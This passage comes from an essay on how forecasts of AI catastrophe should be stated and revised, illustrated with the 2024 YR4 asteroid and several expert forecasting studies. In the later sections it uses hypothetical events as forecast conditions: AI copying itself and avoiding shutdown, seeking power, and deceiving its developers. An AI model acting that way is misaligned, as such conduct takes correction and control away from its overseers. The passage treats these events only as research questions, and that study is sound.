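Licensing is the best choice if the risk is 10%, and it is never more than three percentage points worse than the best. A halt is 17 points worse than the best if the risk is 1%, and planning is 22 points worse if the risk is 50%. A government whose advisers' estimates range from 1% to 50% could therefore choose licensing without deciding who is right. Licensing beats the alternatives at any risk from about 2.5% to 42.5%, so someone who puts the risk at 3% and someone who puts it at 40% should support the same policy.

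Narayanan and Kapoor also favor policies that suit a range of estimates, but only if the policies would do more good than harm even at negligible risk. Licensing fails that test here because it has only drawbacks if the risk is zero. Fire insurance would fail the same test, since it has no benefit if the house can't burn. Their standard allows only measures with other benefits, such as better computer security, and gives no weight to the possibility that the risk is high.

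They have a better case against letting the stakes decide everything. If someone counts every person who might ever live as a victim of extinction, the cost of any policy is tiny compared with the harm, and the probability needed to justify the policy falls almost to zero. Even a risk of one in a billion could then justify a worldwide halt. The exact probability stops mattering only because almost any probability would support the most drastic policy.

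The policies' effects are as uncertain as the risk. Another commenter on the essay points out that P(doom) doesn't specify what people will do about the danger. If astronomers were sure that engineers would deflect an approaching asteroid, they could put the chance of disaster near zero, but that estimate would be no reason to cancel the deflection. Doing nothing is at least clearly defined for an asteroid. AI companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product, so there is no obvious future without safety work to use as a baseline.

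Forecasters can partly solve this by giving two conditional forecasts, one for a world that adopts a policy such as licensing and one for a world that doesn't. If licensing would do 1% as much harm as the catastrophe, it is worth adopting whenever it lowers the risk by more than one percentage point. Two forecasters can agree that it is worth adopting even if one expects the risk to fall from 12% to 6% and the other from 40% to 34%.

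## Rules that a changing estimate should obey

A forecaster who gives a conditional forecast commits herself to giving that estimate if she learns that the condition holds, and her overall estimate today has to be consistent with it. This implies several rules about how an estimate can change, which people can use to check whether a forecaster is consistent without knowing the right number.

### Today's credence is the average of later ones

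Suppose a forecaster will soon learn whether some piece of evidence *E* is true. If she updates by Bayes' rule, her credence in the catastrophe *C* will then be either P(*C* given *E*) or P(*C* given not-*E*). The rules of probability connect these to her credence today:

P(*C*) = P(*E*) × P(*C* given *E*) + P(not-*E*) × P(*C* given not-*E*)

The right side is the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks she is to hold each one. The same is true for any number of possible findings and any later date.

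In an essay he wrote after the release of GPT-4, Carlsmith applies this to GPT-6, which did not yet exist. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". She would put an AI catastrophe at 50% if it is and at 10% if it isn't. Her credence today should be

(0.8 × 50%) + (0.2 × 10%) = 42%

The forecaster's estimate has an 80% chance of rising by 8 percentage points and a 20% chance of falling by 32. Since 0.8 × 8 and 0.2 × 32 are both 6.4, the expected change is zero.

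Carlsmith worries that people give lower probabilities of catastrophe because a future model doesn't feel real to them yet. Someone might say today that a scary smart GPT-6 would put her at only 20%, which makes her overall credence 18%, and then jump to 50% when she sees it. In principle, this inconsistency could cost her money. Today she would agree to sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 if a catastrophe happens, with the sale going ahead only if GPT-6 is scary smart. Once it is, she values the ticket at $50 and would pay $45 to buy it back, so she loses $15 whether or not the catastrophe happens. If GPT-6 isn't scary smart, there is no sale and she gains nothing.

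The rule assumes that a forecaster trusts her later judgment. Someone with a fear of flying may know that she will think a crash much more likely once she is on the plane, but she shouldn't raise her estimate now, because her fear isn't evidence. On AI, Carlsmith mostly trusts his future self, who will have seen more, and this holds even if his future self is less worried. If he meets a very advanced AI and finds it less frightening than he expected, he will take that as a sign that his earlier estimate was too high.

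### At most a 1 in *x* chance of growing *x*-fold

A forecaster's current credence should equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose her credence is 1%, and she thinks there is a 20% chance that it will someday reach 10%. Even if it dropped to zero in every other case, the average would be 0.2 × 10% = 2%, so her credence should already be at least 2%. In general, if a credence *p* has a probability *q* of growing at least *x*-fold, the average of the later credences is at least *q* × *x* × *p*. Since that average must equal *p*, *q* can be at most 1/*x*.

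The bound applies to her whole future, not just one date. She can imagine stopping when her credence first reaches the higher level, and the averaging rule also holds for her credence at that point. For very high credences, the same bound applies to her credence that there will be no catastrophe.

| Credence today | Later credence | Highest chance of ever reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% or more | 50% |
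| 1% | 10% or more | 10% |
| 0.00002% | 0.2% or more | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.00002% | 1% or more | 1 in 50,000 |
| 99.99% | 99% or less | 1 in 100 |
| 99.99% | 50% or less | 1 in 5,000 |

Evidence that a person expected can't raise her estimate much. Someone who shares Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002%, and who moves to 1% after seeing an impressive new model, should have thought beforehand that she had at most a 1 in 50,000 chance of ever being that worried. If she had thought the model at least 50% likely to be that impressive, seeing it could at most double her estimate, to 0.00004%.

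Thorstad shows no sign of breaking the rule. Carlsmith reports that Thorstad came to consider his own estimate "too generous" and doubts that estimating AI risk makes methodological sense. He was still a skeptic in 2026.

The bound is more awkward for people who are waiting for a particular signal. Suppose someone says her credence will stay below 0.1% until a journal like *Nature* publishes the argument. If she thinks there is a 10% chance of that happening in the next ten years, and publication would raise her credence above 1%, her credence should already be above 0.1%. Carlsmith makes the same point about people who were waiting for experts to worry.

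At the other extreme, Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of doom at 99.99%, can consistently give at most a 1% chance that his estimate will ever fall to 99%. He therefore has to think either that a working treaty or a breakthrough in alignment is extremely unlikely, or that it would leave him almost as sure of doom.

A large revision doesn't prove that someone broke the rule, since events with a 10% chance do happen. Someone whose credence is 10% can also follow the rule while being up to 90% sure that her credence will fall to zero.

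### When the direction is predictable

The averaging rule allows a forecaster to predict which way her estimate will probably move, though people sometimes think it forbids this. Carlsmith's example is a person who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to read the result in a newspaper. Her estimate has a 99% chance of rising to 100% and a 1% chance of falling to zero. The likely small rise and the unlikely large fall cancel out, so she has no reason to move in advance. Someone who misunderstands this might see her estimate rising week after week and jump straight to 100%, ignoring the chance that she is wrong.

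People should usually expect new evidence to support what they already believe. Someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely should therefore usually expect to become less worried, for example because researchers learn to inspect AI systems' reasoning or find no signs of deception. If she keeps getting more worried, either the news has been surprisingly bad or her first estimate was too low.

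Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, told Carlsmith about a possible exception. A person in a boat is 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles downriver. If there isn't one, a sign after the first mile will say so. If there is, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill her. Her credence that she will die is 0.8 × 10% = 8%. There is a 20% chance that she will see the sign and her credence will drop to zero, and an 80% chance that she won't and it will rise to 10%. She therefore expects to become more worried about something that she thinks probably won't happen. Most likely, her credence will rise to 10% and then fall to zero when the waterfall turns out to be small.

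Carlsmith thinks some reasonable views about AI follow this pattern. A forecaster may consider AGI likely by 2070, put the risk it brings at a few percent, and expect little evidence about that risk until AGI arrives. She should expect to become more worried as AGI gets closer, then less worried if all goes well. But the rise has a limit. In the boat example, a missing sign raises the estimate from 8% to 10%, so a person in the boat who reaches 50% has either learned something else or made a mistake earlier. The example also assumes that the person can't hear from upstream how big the waterfall is. If today's AI systems offer clues about whether people can control later ones, the forecaster's estimate could start to fall much sooner.

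Evidence must also be able to move an estimate in either direction. In 2018, Carlsmith overheard someone say that he would accept empirical arguments for concern but "only a priori arguments for comfort". That position breaks the averaging rule. If catching an AI system deceiving its developers would raise someone's estimate, looking for deception and not finding it must lower the estimate, at least a little.

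### Asteroid 2024 YR4

In early 2025, astronomers' estimate of the probability that an actual asteroid would hit Earth rose and then collapsed. A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid, 2024 YR4, on December 27, 2024, and automated systems soon found that it might hit Earth on December 22, 2032. It was 40 to 90 meters wide, big enough to devastate a local area but far too small to threaten humanity. Farnocchia (2025), in *Potential impactor 2024 YR4*, reports that the impact probability rose steadily until it crossed 1% on January 27. Of the later figures in the table, the one for February 7 comes from NewsNation's *Asteroid heading toward Earth?* (2025) and the rest come from NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025). Astronomy's *Asteroid 2024 YR4’s odds of hitting Earth in 2032* (2025) gives the date of the last one.

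| Date in 2025 | Chance of hitting Earth |
|---|---|
| January 27 | 1% |
| February 7 | 2.3% |
| February 18 | 3.1% |
| February 19 | 1.5% |
| February 20 | 0.28% |
| February 24 | 0.004% |

The European Space Agency's (ESA) own estimate peaked at 2.8% on February 18. That day, ESA (2025) said that the rise was expected as measurements improved and might continue. Astronomers could place the asteroid only within a region of possible positions. As they narrowed that region, Earth filled a larger share of it, so the probability rose. Once Earth was outside the region, the probability would quickly drop to zero.

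A simplified version shows why a rise was likely. The asteroid has 100 equally likely positions, one of which is Earth's, so the chance of impact is 1%. New observations then rule out ten positions. There is a 10% chance that Earth's is among them, in which case an impact is ruled out. Otherwise 90 positions remain, and the chance of impact rises to 1.1%. If this continues until 32 positions remain and Earth's is still one of them, the chance of impact is about 3.1%, and a miss is still about 97% likely. The chance of getting that far is 32%, the maximum that the 1 in *x* bound allows.

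So it was a mistake to see the rise as a trend toward impact. It was also a mistake to think astronomers should have reported zero because such numbers usually fall. The 3.1% estimate already accounted for the likely fall, since it implied a 96.9% chance of a miss.

The same asteroid then caused a second alarm, for the Moon. The chance of a lunar impact was 1.7% when NASA declared Earth safe, and it later reached 4%. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) gives the measurements behind that figure. On one axis of a plane centered on Earth, the asteroid's predicted position was 269,000 km from Earth, with a standard deviation of 23,000 km. It would hit the Moon if the true distance was between 257,870 and 260,500 km. A bell curve with these values puts 4.2% of the probability in that range. The table shows what happens if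 the prediction stays at 269,000 km and only the uncertainty changes.

| Standard deviation | Chance of hitting the Moon |
|---|---|
| 100,000 km | 1.0% |
| 23,000 km (the real value) | 4.2% |
| 10,000 km | 6.5% |
| 5,000 km | 3.2% |
| 2,000 km | 0.001% |

Better measurements concentrate the probability more tightly around the prediction. This first raises the probability that the true value lies in the band, because the band is close to the prediction, and later lowers it as the distribution becomes too narrow to reach the band. In reality the prediction also moves, and nobody can know in advance whether it will move toward the Moon or away from it. In February 2026, observations by the James Webb Space Telescope changed the prediction to 280,610 km, with a standard deviation of 720 km. That is almost 28 standard deviations from the band, so astronomers ruled out an impact.

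How quickly such an alarm ends depends on when evidence becomes available. *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full moon stopped observations from February 9 to 15, and that the probability dropped when some of the world's largest telescopes resumed work. In 2004, the estimate for a bigger asteroid, Apophis, reached almost 3%. That alarm lasted only a few days, because astronomers found Apophis in archived images from three months before its discovery.

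Astronomers can also check roughly how often such alarms should happen, which nobody can do for warnings about AI. Farnocchia's slides give an average of about 5,000 years between impacts of this size. If one in 100 asteroids that reach a 1% probability goes on to hit, there should be about 100 such alarms in 5,000 years, or one every 50 years.

### How much an estimate should move in total

Someone could keep to the 1 in *x* bound at every step and still change her mind suspiciously often. Augenblick and Rabin (2019) devised a test for this in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a person's credence, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. For anyone who updates by Bayes' rule, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

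The proof is short. If a credence goes from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

By the averaging rule, *q* equals *p* on average, so the right side is zero on average. This is true of every step, so it is also true of the whole sequence.

When a person finally learns the answer, her uncertainty is zero, so her total expected movement is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is her first credence. The river example confirms this:

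| What happens | Credence in dying | Chance | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign, no waterfall | 8% → 0% | 20% | 0.0064 |
| Small waterfall | 8% → 10% → 0% | 72% | 0.0104 |
| Deadly waterfall | 8% → 10% → 100% | 8% | 0.8104 |

The average of the three movements, weighted by their chances, is 0.0736, which is 0.08 × 0.92. Most of it comes from the unlikely case in which she dies.

A forecaster who starts at 10% should expect her squared changes to add up to 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 by the time she learns the answer. If she goes up to 30% and back, they already add up to 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. But she is at 10% again, so she should still expect another 0.09. A few such swings are a sign that she is reacting to news that tells her little. The published figures for 2024 YR4 started at 1%, for which the expected total is 0.0099, but their squared changes from January 27 to February 24 add up to only about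 0.0006.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 people about 291 geopolitical events. The forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat the error in the second half. Careless reporting is an unlikely explanation, because reporting errors would have needed a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points at a true credence of 50% to produce this much excess movement. Prices on a sports betting market moved only 4.6% too much, or 1.2% after the researchers removed very small trades.

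An estimate can move too much because the forecaster overreacts to new evidence or gives too little weight to what they already knew, and too little because they underreact or cling to an early impression. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that the same people can overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If AI forecasters are similar, a steady stream of minor news will move their estimates too much, while a major discovery may move them too little.

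We can't tell from one person's history of estimates whether she is updating properly, because a perfectly rational forecaster may happen to get news that points one way and then the other. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if a rational forecaster starts at 10%, there is at most a 5% chance that the squares of her changes will add up to more than 1.64. Twenty swings from 10% to 30% and back add up to 1.6, so even a forecaster who made all of them would pass this test. The limit is so high because it has to hold for every possible sequence of evidence. A history with very little movement is also inconclusive. If a politician will win unless he makes a gaffe, and the weeks pass without one, a rational observer's credence that he will win can rise to 100% in tiny steps.

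A forecaster can also pass with a bad estimate, since the test doesn't detect a wrong starting point or evidence she never looked at. More forecast histories make the test more powerful, but they need to cover many separate events. A thousand people forecasting an AI catastrophe are following the same news about one event, so a single surprise could make all of them look irrational.

### Why Carlsmith doubled his estimate

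Carlsmith published his 5% estimate in 2021 and more than doubled it soon afterwards. Under the 1 in *x* bound, he should have given at most a 50% chance to an increase that large. The increase alone therefore doesn't prove he made a mistake, and he accepts that he may have received enough worrying evidence in between to justify it. But he mainly blames the first estimate, and writes that it may be best to admit "I was just wrong".

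His reason is an inconsistency that he could have found in 2021. He had given a 65% chance that people would be able to build highly capable planning systems by 2070. Nearly all of his 5% probability of catastrophe depended on this, so his probability of catastrophe if such systems existed was 5% / 65%, or about 8%. This implied that if he saw machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he would still be about 92% sure that there would be no catastrophe. When he thought about it, he expected to be much more frightened.

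Progress in AI can't explain the whole change. If he had become certain that such systems were coming and learned nothing else, his estimate would have risen only to about 8%. To reach 10% while keeping the 65%, he had to raise the risk from such systems to about 15%.

Carlsmith noticed the same problem in his reactions to other news. He had expected language models to improve quickly, yet he became more worried when he used the new ones. In 2023, researchers built a simulated town whose 25 AI characters held a Valentine's Day party. A friend had predicted such experiments months earlier, and Carlsmith hadn't doubted the prediction, but reading about this one still made him feel more strongly that people might be living in a simulation. When someone reacts strongly to news she expected, either her earlier credence or her reaction is wrong, and the averaging rule doesn't determine which. Carlsmith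 tends to trust the reaction, because he thinks people have trouble taking abstract dangers seriously until they see them up close. A skeptic could reply that vivid demonstrations frighten people more than they should.

### When to abandon an old number

These rules describe someone who has assigned a probability to every piece of evidence she might see, forgets nothing and has already thought of every argument. Real forecasters fall short in several ways.

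Forecasters can't list the arguments they haven't thought of yet, but they can ask whether more thinking would be likely to raise their estimate on average, and raise it now if so. This reasoning works badly for extreme numbers that people make up on the spot. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed for a probability that the next US president will be a potato. She says 1 in 10⁵⁰, then changes it to 1 in 10⁴⁰. By the bound, she should have given that revision at most a 1 in 10 billion chance, but the change shows only that she never had a precise credence about potatoes.

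People also forget evidence. Augenblick and Rabin describe a similar problem in a computer program that estimates a baseball team's chance of winning from the current score alone. Suppose the team has won every past game in which it led 2–0, but only 75% of those in which it led 2–1. When the score goes from 2–0 to 2–1, the program's estimate drops from 100% to 75%, because it doesn't use the earlier score. A forecaster who lowers her estimate after reading a good rebuttal can drift back up if she forgets the rebuttal. She can prevent this by writing down her reasons along with the number.

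Carlsmith's estimate swings between 1% and 10% with his mood. On some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the argument for doom seems too specific to be likely. Someone who treated these swings as real updates would be breaking the rules badly. An estimate that obeys them has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever rising from 1% to 10%, and then at most a 90/99 chance, or about 91%, of returning to 1%. One full cycle has at most about a 9% chance, and two have less than 1%. Grace suggests that a person may be able to keep only part of her evidence in mind at once, and that different parts stand out on different days. If so, she should average her answers instead of reporting the latest one. If Carlsmith's two moods were equally common, the average would be 5.5%, close to the number he published.

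Sometimes a forecaster should drop her old number altogether. Suppose someone who shared Thorstad's 0.00002% sees AI systems seeking power and running laboratories with little supervision, and now thinks 20% is about right. By the bound, she should have given herself at most a 1 in a million chance of ever reaching 20%. Given that she has, her old number was far more likely to be badly wrong than sound, so she shouldn't settle on something much lower than 20% just to stay consistent with it. Say there was a 1% chance that it was badly wrong, and a 10% chance that someone with such a bad estimate would later make a revision this large. The chance of both is 1 in 1,000, a thousand times the chance of such a revision from a sound estimate.

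Before dropping her old estimate, she should check whether it rested on evidence she has since forgotten, and whether she is reacting like the nervous flier. The same applies to someone who was nearly certain of doom and now sees signs of hope. Carlsmith suspects that people stick to old estimates more out of embarrassment and group loyalty than out of concern for Bayes' rule.

She should also tell people why the number changed. Going from 5% to 10% changes the odds from 1:19 to 1:9, so readers may assume she found evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2 and raise their own estimates accordingly. If she was only correcting a mistake in her earlier reasoning, they have no new evidence about AI, and only those who relied on her old number or made the same mistake need to change their estimates.

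## What evidence should move an estimate, and by how much

LEAP's experts have said in advance how much AI progress should change their estimates. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them how likely AI was to kill a tenth of humanity if progress up to 2030 was slow, and if it was rapid. The table compares their median answers with their estimates without either assumption.

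| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | No assumption | If progress is rapid | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 24% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 25% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 38% |

The last column assumes that progress must be either slow or rapid, so the overall estimate is a weighted average of the two conditional estimates. For 2050, a 25% weight on rapid progress gives (0.25 × 5%) + (0.75 × 1%) = 2%. But rapid progress up to 2030 can't have a 25% chance in one row and a 38% chance in another, so something is wrong with this calculation.

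One problem is that progress could fall between the two scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the average expert in an earlier LEAP survey gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for something in between. These figures come from the question that readers accused the institute of misdescribing, so they may not be the experts' own probabilities. If they are roughly right, the 2% estimate for 2050 implies a risk of about 1.2% in the middle scenario, barely higher than if progress is slow.

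The other problem is that medians don't have to fit together, even when every expert is consistent. Imagine three experts who all give slow and rapid progress a 50% chance each:

| | If slow | If rapid | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| Expert B | 3% | 5% | 4% |
| Expert C | 0.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Median | 1% | 5% | 4% |

A reader who had only the medians would infer a 75% chance of rapid progress, which none of the three believes.

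The LEAP medians still give a rough idea of how much news about AI progress should matter. The rise from 2% to 5% if progress is rapid multiplies the odds by about 2.6, and the fall from 2% to 1% if it is slow halves them. Someone who starts at 10% and thinks the evidence is as strong as these experts do should therefore move to about 22% if progress is rapid and about 5% if it is slow. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

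AIRO's conditional forecasts cover a shorter period. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the models' estimates for 2030 rise 1.42-fold if the top score on an index of AI capabilities six months ahead reaches the 75th percentile of each model's own prediction. That would raise the headline figure from 0.47% to about 0.67%. The models' median prediction for March 10, 2027 was a score of 176. On that date, anyone can check whether AIRO's estimate has moved as forecast, although the estimate may by then come partly from different models, because AIRO always uses the highest-scoring ones.

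A conditional forecast is most useful when someone can test whether its condition has been met. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median forecast among 46 experts was a 0.3% yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median rose to 1.5% on the assumption that language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Researchers can run that test, whereas people may argue for years about whether progress has been "rapid".

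A conditional forecast describes what a person would believe after learning that something had happened, which can differ from the effect of the event itself. Strict new AI laws might make people safer, but a forecaster could reasonably become more worried on hearing that a government had passed them, because the government might have been responding to something alarming.

### Which events would be most informative

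McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, developed a way to find events that would change people's minds about AI. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. Interviewees then thought of events that would raise their estimate a lot and had at least a 10% chance of happening by a date such as 2030. They chose the best one, gave a new estimate assuming it had happened, and repeated the process for later dates. The answers form a tree in which each branch leads to a different probability of extinction.

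The researchers turned these ideas into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, which helped the researchers choose 13 for closer study. Participants then spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

McCaslin and colleagues ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects to learn from the answer. With *C* for the catastrophe and *E* for the event, it is

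P(*E*) × D(P(*C* given *E*), P(*C*)) + P(not-*E*) × D(P(*C* given not-*E*), P(*C*))

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far a new credence *q* is from an old credence *p*:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

If *q* is the right probability, D is the average improvement in a logarithmic score from reporting *q* instead of *p*. An event is therefore valuable if it would change the estimate a lot and is reasonably likely to happen. An event that settles whether the catastrophe will happen has the highest possible value, and the researchers report each question's value as a share of that maximum.

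*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the example of a forecaster who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. With logarithms to base 10, the divergences of these two estimates from her current one are 0.0080 and 0.0027, so the value of the question is (0.35 × 0.0080) + (0.65 × 0.0027) ≈ 0.0045. The maximum for someone at 20% is 0.217, so the answer would resolve only about 2% of her uncertainty, though that makes it a good question by the standards of these studies.

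The table gives the average share of the maximum for some of the highest-ranked questions.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response does little to reduce the danger | 6.3% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from voting, moving freely or using their money | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| By 2030, experts think extinction-level pathogens will soon be feasible and cheap | 1.4% | 0.2% |
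| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI because it sought power | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| By 2070, investment in AI is high, but alignment looks very hard and gets little political attention | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| By 2070, nobody has built an aligned AGI | 0.4% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters would mostly revise their estimates in response to actual harm, while the experts gave more weight to whether researchers could solve alignment. But only four to six experts answered each question, and none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The superforecasters' 3.6% comes largely from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The evidence that the method works as a whole is stronger. The method's questions about events up to 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions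 on forecasting sites.

An event can be informative but come too late to be a useful warning. Once AI has killed a million people, there may be little time left to prevent a larger disaster. Forecasters can also revise their estimates in opposite directions after the same event. If nobody had built an aligned AGI by 2070, the experts would on average become more worried, but the superforecasters would become less worried, probably because they would suspect that nobody had built any AGI.

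Forecasters also can't treat these events as independent. On average, the superforecasters said the first four events in the table would multiply their risk estimates by about 23, 13, 1.9 and 2.4. Together, those factors would multiply the risk by about 1,400, turning their average estimate of 0.25% into an impossible 350%. When seven of them later considered all four events together, their combined answers implied a risk only about 11 times their estimate at the time. The events overlap, because a world in which AI kills a million people is probably also one in which it seeks power.

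### Why two groups hardly moved

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute used the same measure to study why people disagree about AI. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, mostly researchers on AI safety and related questions. Both groups forecast whether AI would cause human extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years, by 2100. For eight weeks they read, debated online and talked in pairs. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

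| Median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |

Much of this small convergence had little to do with the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap.

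The participants looked for events before 2030 that would bring their forecasts closer together. The best question they found was whether METR (an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities) or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and would raise their probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it happened. The median worried participant gave it a 25% chance and would lower their probability of catastrophe from 25% to about 23% if it didn't.

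Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the effect for a typical pair, a skeptic at 0.2% and a worried participant at 22.9%. They expected the gap to shrink by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. It shrinks only because they gave the finding a 22% chance, a compromise between the worried participant's 31.5% and the skeptic's 15%. Using 31.5%, the worried participant expected no change on average in their own forecast, as the averaging rule requires.

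Faster economic growth, which people often discuss as a sign of dangerous AI, turned out to be a poor test. The worried group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%. Such growth would make ten of the 22 participants more worried and eight less worried, and four wouldn't change their estimates. Some thought it would show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, and others thought it would show that people had learned to control AI.

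The groups differed more about the distant future. Both gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable. The skeptics thus expected similar dangers but much later, which would give people more time to deal with them.

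The two groups also disagreed about method, and each thought the other was making the extraordinary claim. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments, while the worried group thought past trends were a poor guide to a technology this new.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggests that the worried group has to rely on theory, because anyone who expects a break with the past must explain why it will come. Skeptics can simply point out that nothing like this has ever happened. Another commenter replies that such theories are usually wrong, even when they are needed, and that a theory's failure to persuade a group of proven forecasters is strong evidence against it. That is a reason to lower a very high estimate, although the superforecasters earned their records on questions about the next year or two.

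The project's results also cast doubt on whether people will revise as they say they will. Worried participants often said that particular AI policies would hardly change their estimates, yet a few lowered theirs substantially because of growing political attention. In another question, they imagined that AI had caused two deadly incidents by 2030, the second worse than the first. After about ten minutes' thought, their median estimate for this case was 37%, up from 25% at the start. When they spent about an hour on a more careful version of the question, their median was 17%.

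### Years without a disaster

Each year without a catastrophe is evidence of safety, but usually weak evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the world has no risk and a 50% chance that it has a constant risk of 20% per decade. Her estimate for the next ten years is then 10%. If the world is the dangerous one, the chance of getting through five years safely is √0.8, or about 89%. After five safe years, her credence in the dangerous world is 0.89 / (0.89 + 1), or about 47%, so her estimate for the following ten years is 0.47 × 20%, or about 9.4%.

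The effect is much larger if the dangerous world is very dangerous:

| Risk per decade in the dangerous world | Ten-year estimate now | After 5 safe years | After 20 safe years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 0.99% | 0.98% |
| 20% | 10% | 9.4% | 7.8% |
| 50% | 25% | 21% | 10% |
| 90% | 45% | 22% | 0.9% |

Someone who expects disaster almost immediately should change her mind if it doesn't come within a few years, but someone who puts the risk at 2% per decade will learn almost nothing from a lifetime without one.

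An estimate with a fixed deadline drops faster, but mainly because less time is left. If the forecaster with the 10% estimate had meant "by the end of 2036", five years without a catastrophe would lower her estimate to about 5% at the end of 2031, though her estimate of the risk in any given year would fall only slightly.

Safe years aren't evidence about a danger that hasn't started yet. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI can't cause a catastrophe until it can do all the work of AI researchers, and that the risk will then be either zero or 20% per decade, with equal odds. Until AI reaches that level, safe years are equally likely under both possibilities, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Her estimate for the first decade after AI reaches that level stays at 10%, but her estimate for the next ten calendar years should rise as AI gets closer to it.

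Many accounts of AI catastrophe also predict smaller accidents on the way, so the absence of such accidents is evidence against those accounts. LEAP's experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would drive an event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. They thought that such an event, if it happened, was as likely as not to come by 2035, which implies a 31% chance by that date. An expert with these views who sees no such event by 2035 should lower the 62% to (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or 45%. How much that should lower the expert's estimate of extinction risk depends on how confidently they expected smaller accidents to come first.

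### Whether survivors can learn from surviving

People have long disputed whether human survival is any evidence of safety. Nobody can observe their own extinction, so anyone who checks will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was high or low. On this view the likelihood ratio is 1, and the forecaster should stay at 10% after five safe years.

The philosopher John Leslie's example of a firing squad suggests otherwise. If fifty expert marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss, he should suspect that they meant to miss, even though he couldn't have observed any other outcome. Conditional forecasts lead to the same conclusion. Before the five years begin, the forecaster can calculate the risk for the following decade on the assumption that humanity survives until then, and she gets 9.4%. When the five years are over, she has learned exactly what she assumed, so going back to 10%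 would contradict her earlier forecast without any new evidence.

A record of past disasters is harder to interpret when it goes back to before humans existed. Humans could evolve only on a planet that had not recently been devastated, so people on a dangerous planet that had been lucky would find a similar record to people on a safe one. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argue that we therefore risk underestimating the probability of disasters that would have prevented us from existing. Whether they are right depends on whether people should treat their own existence as evidence that the world is safe, which philosophers dispute.

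The dispute matters little for forecasts about the coming decades. It makes a difference of 0.6 percentage points in the example, and forecasters can avoid it by using evidence about events that people would survive to record, such as near misses and smaller disasters. The 81 years without wartime use of nuclear weapons are mostly evidence of this kind, since a single bomb would have left billions of people alive.

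### Dramatic events and failed alarms

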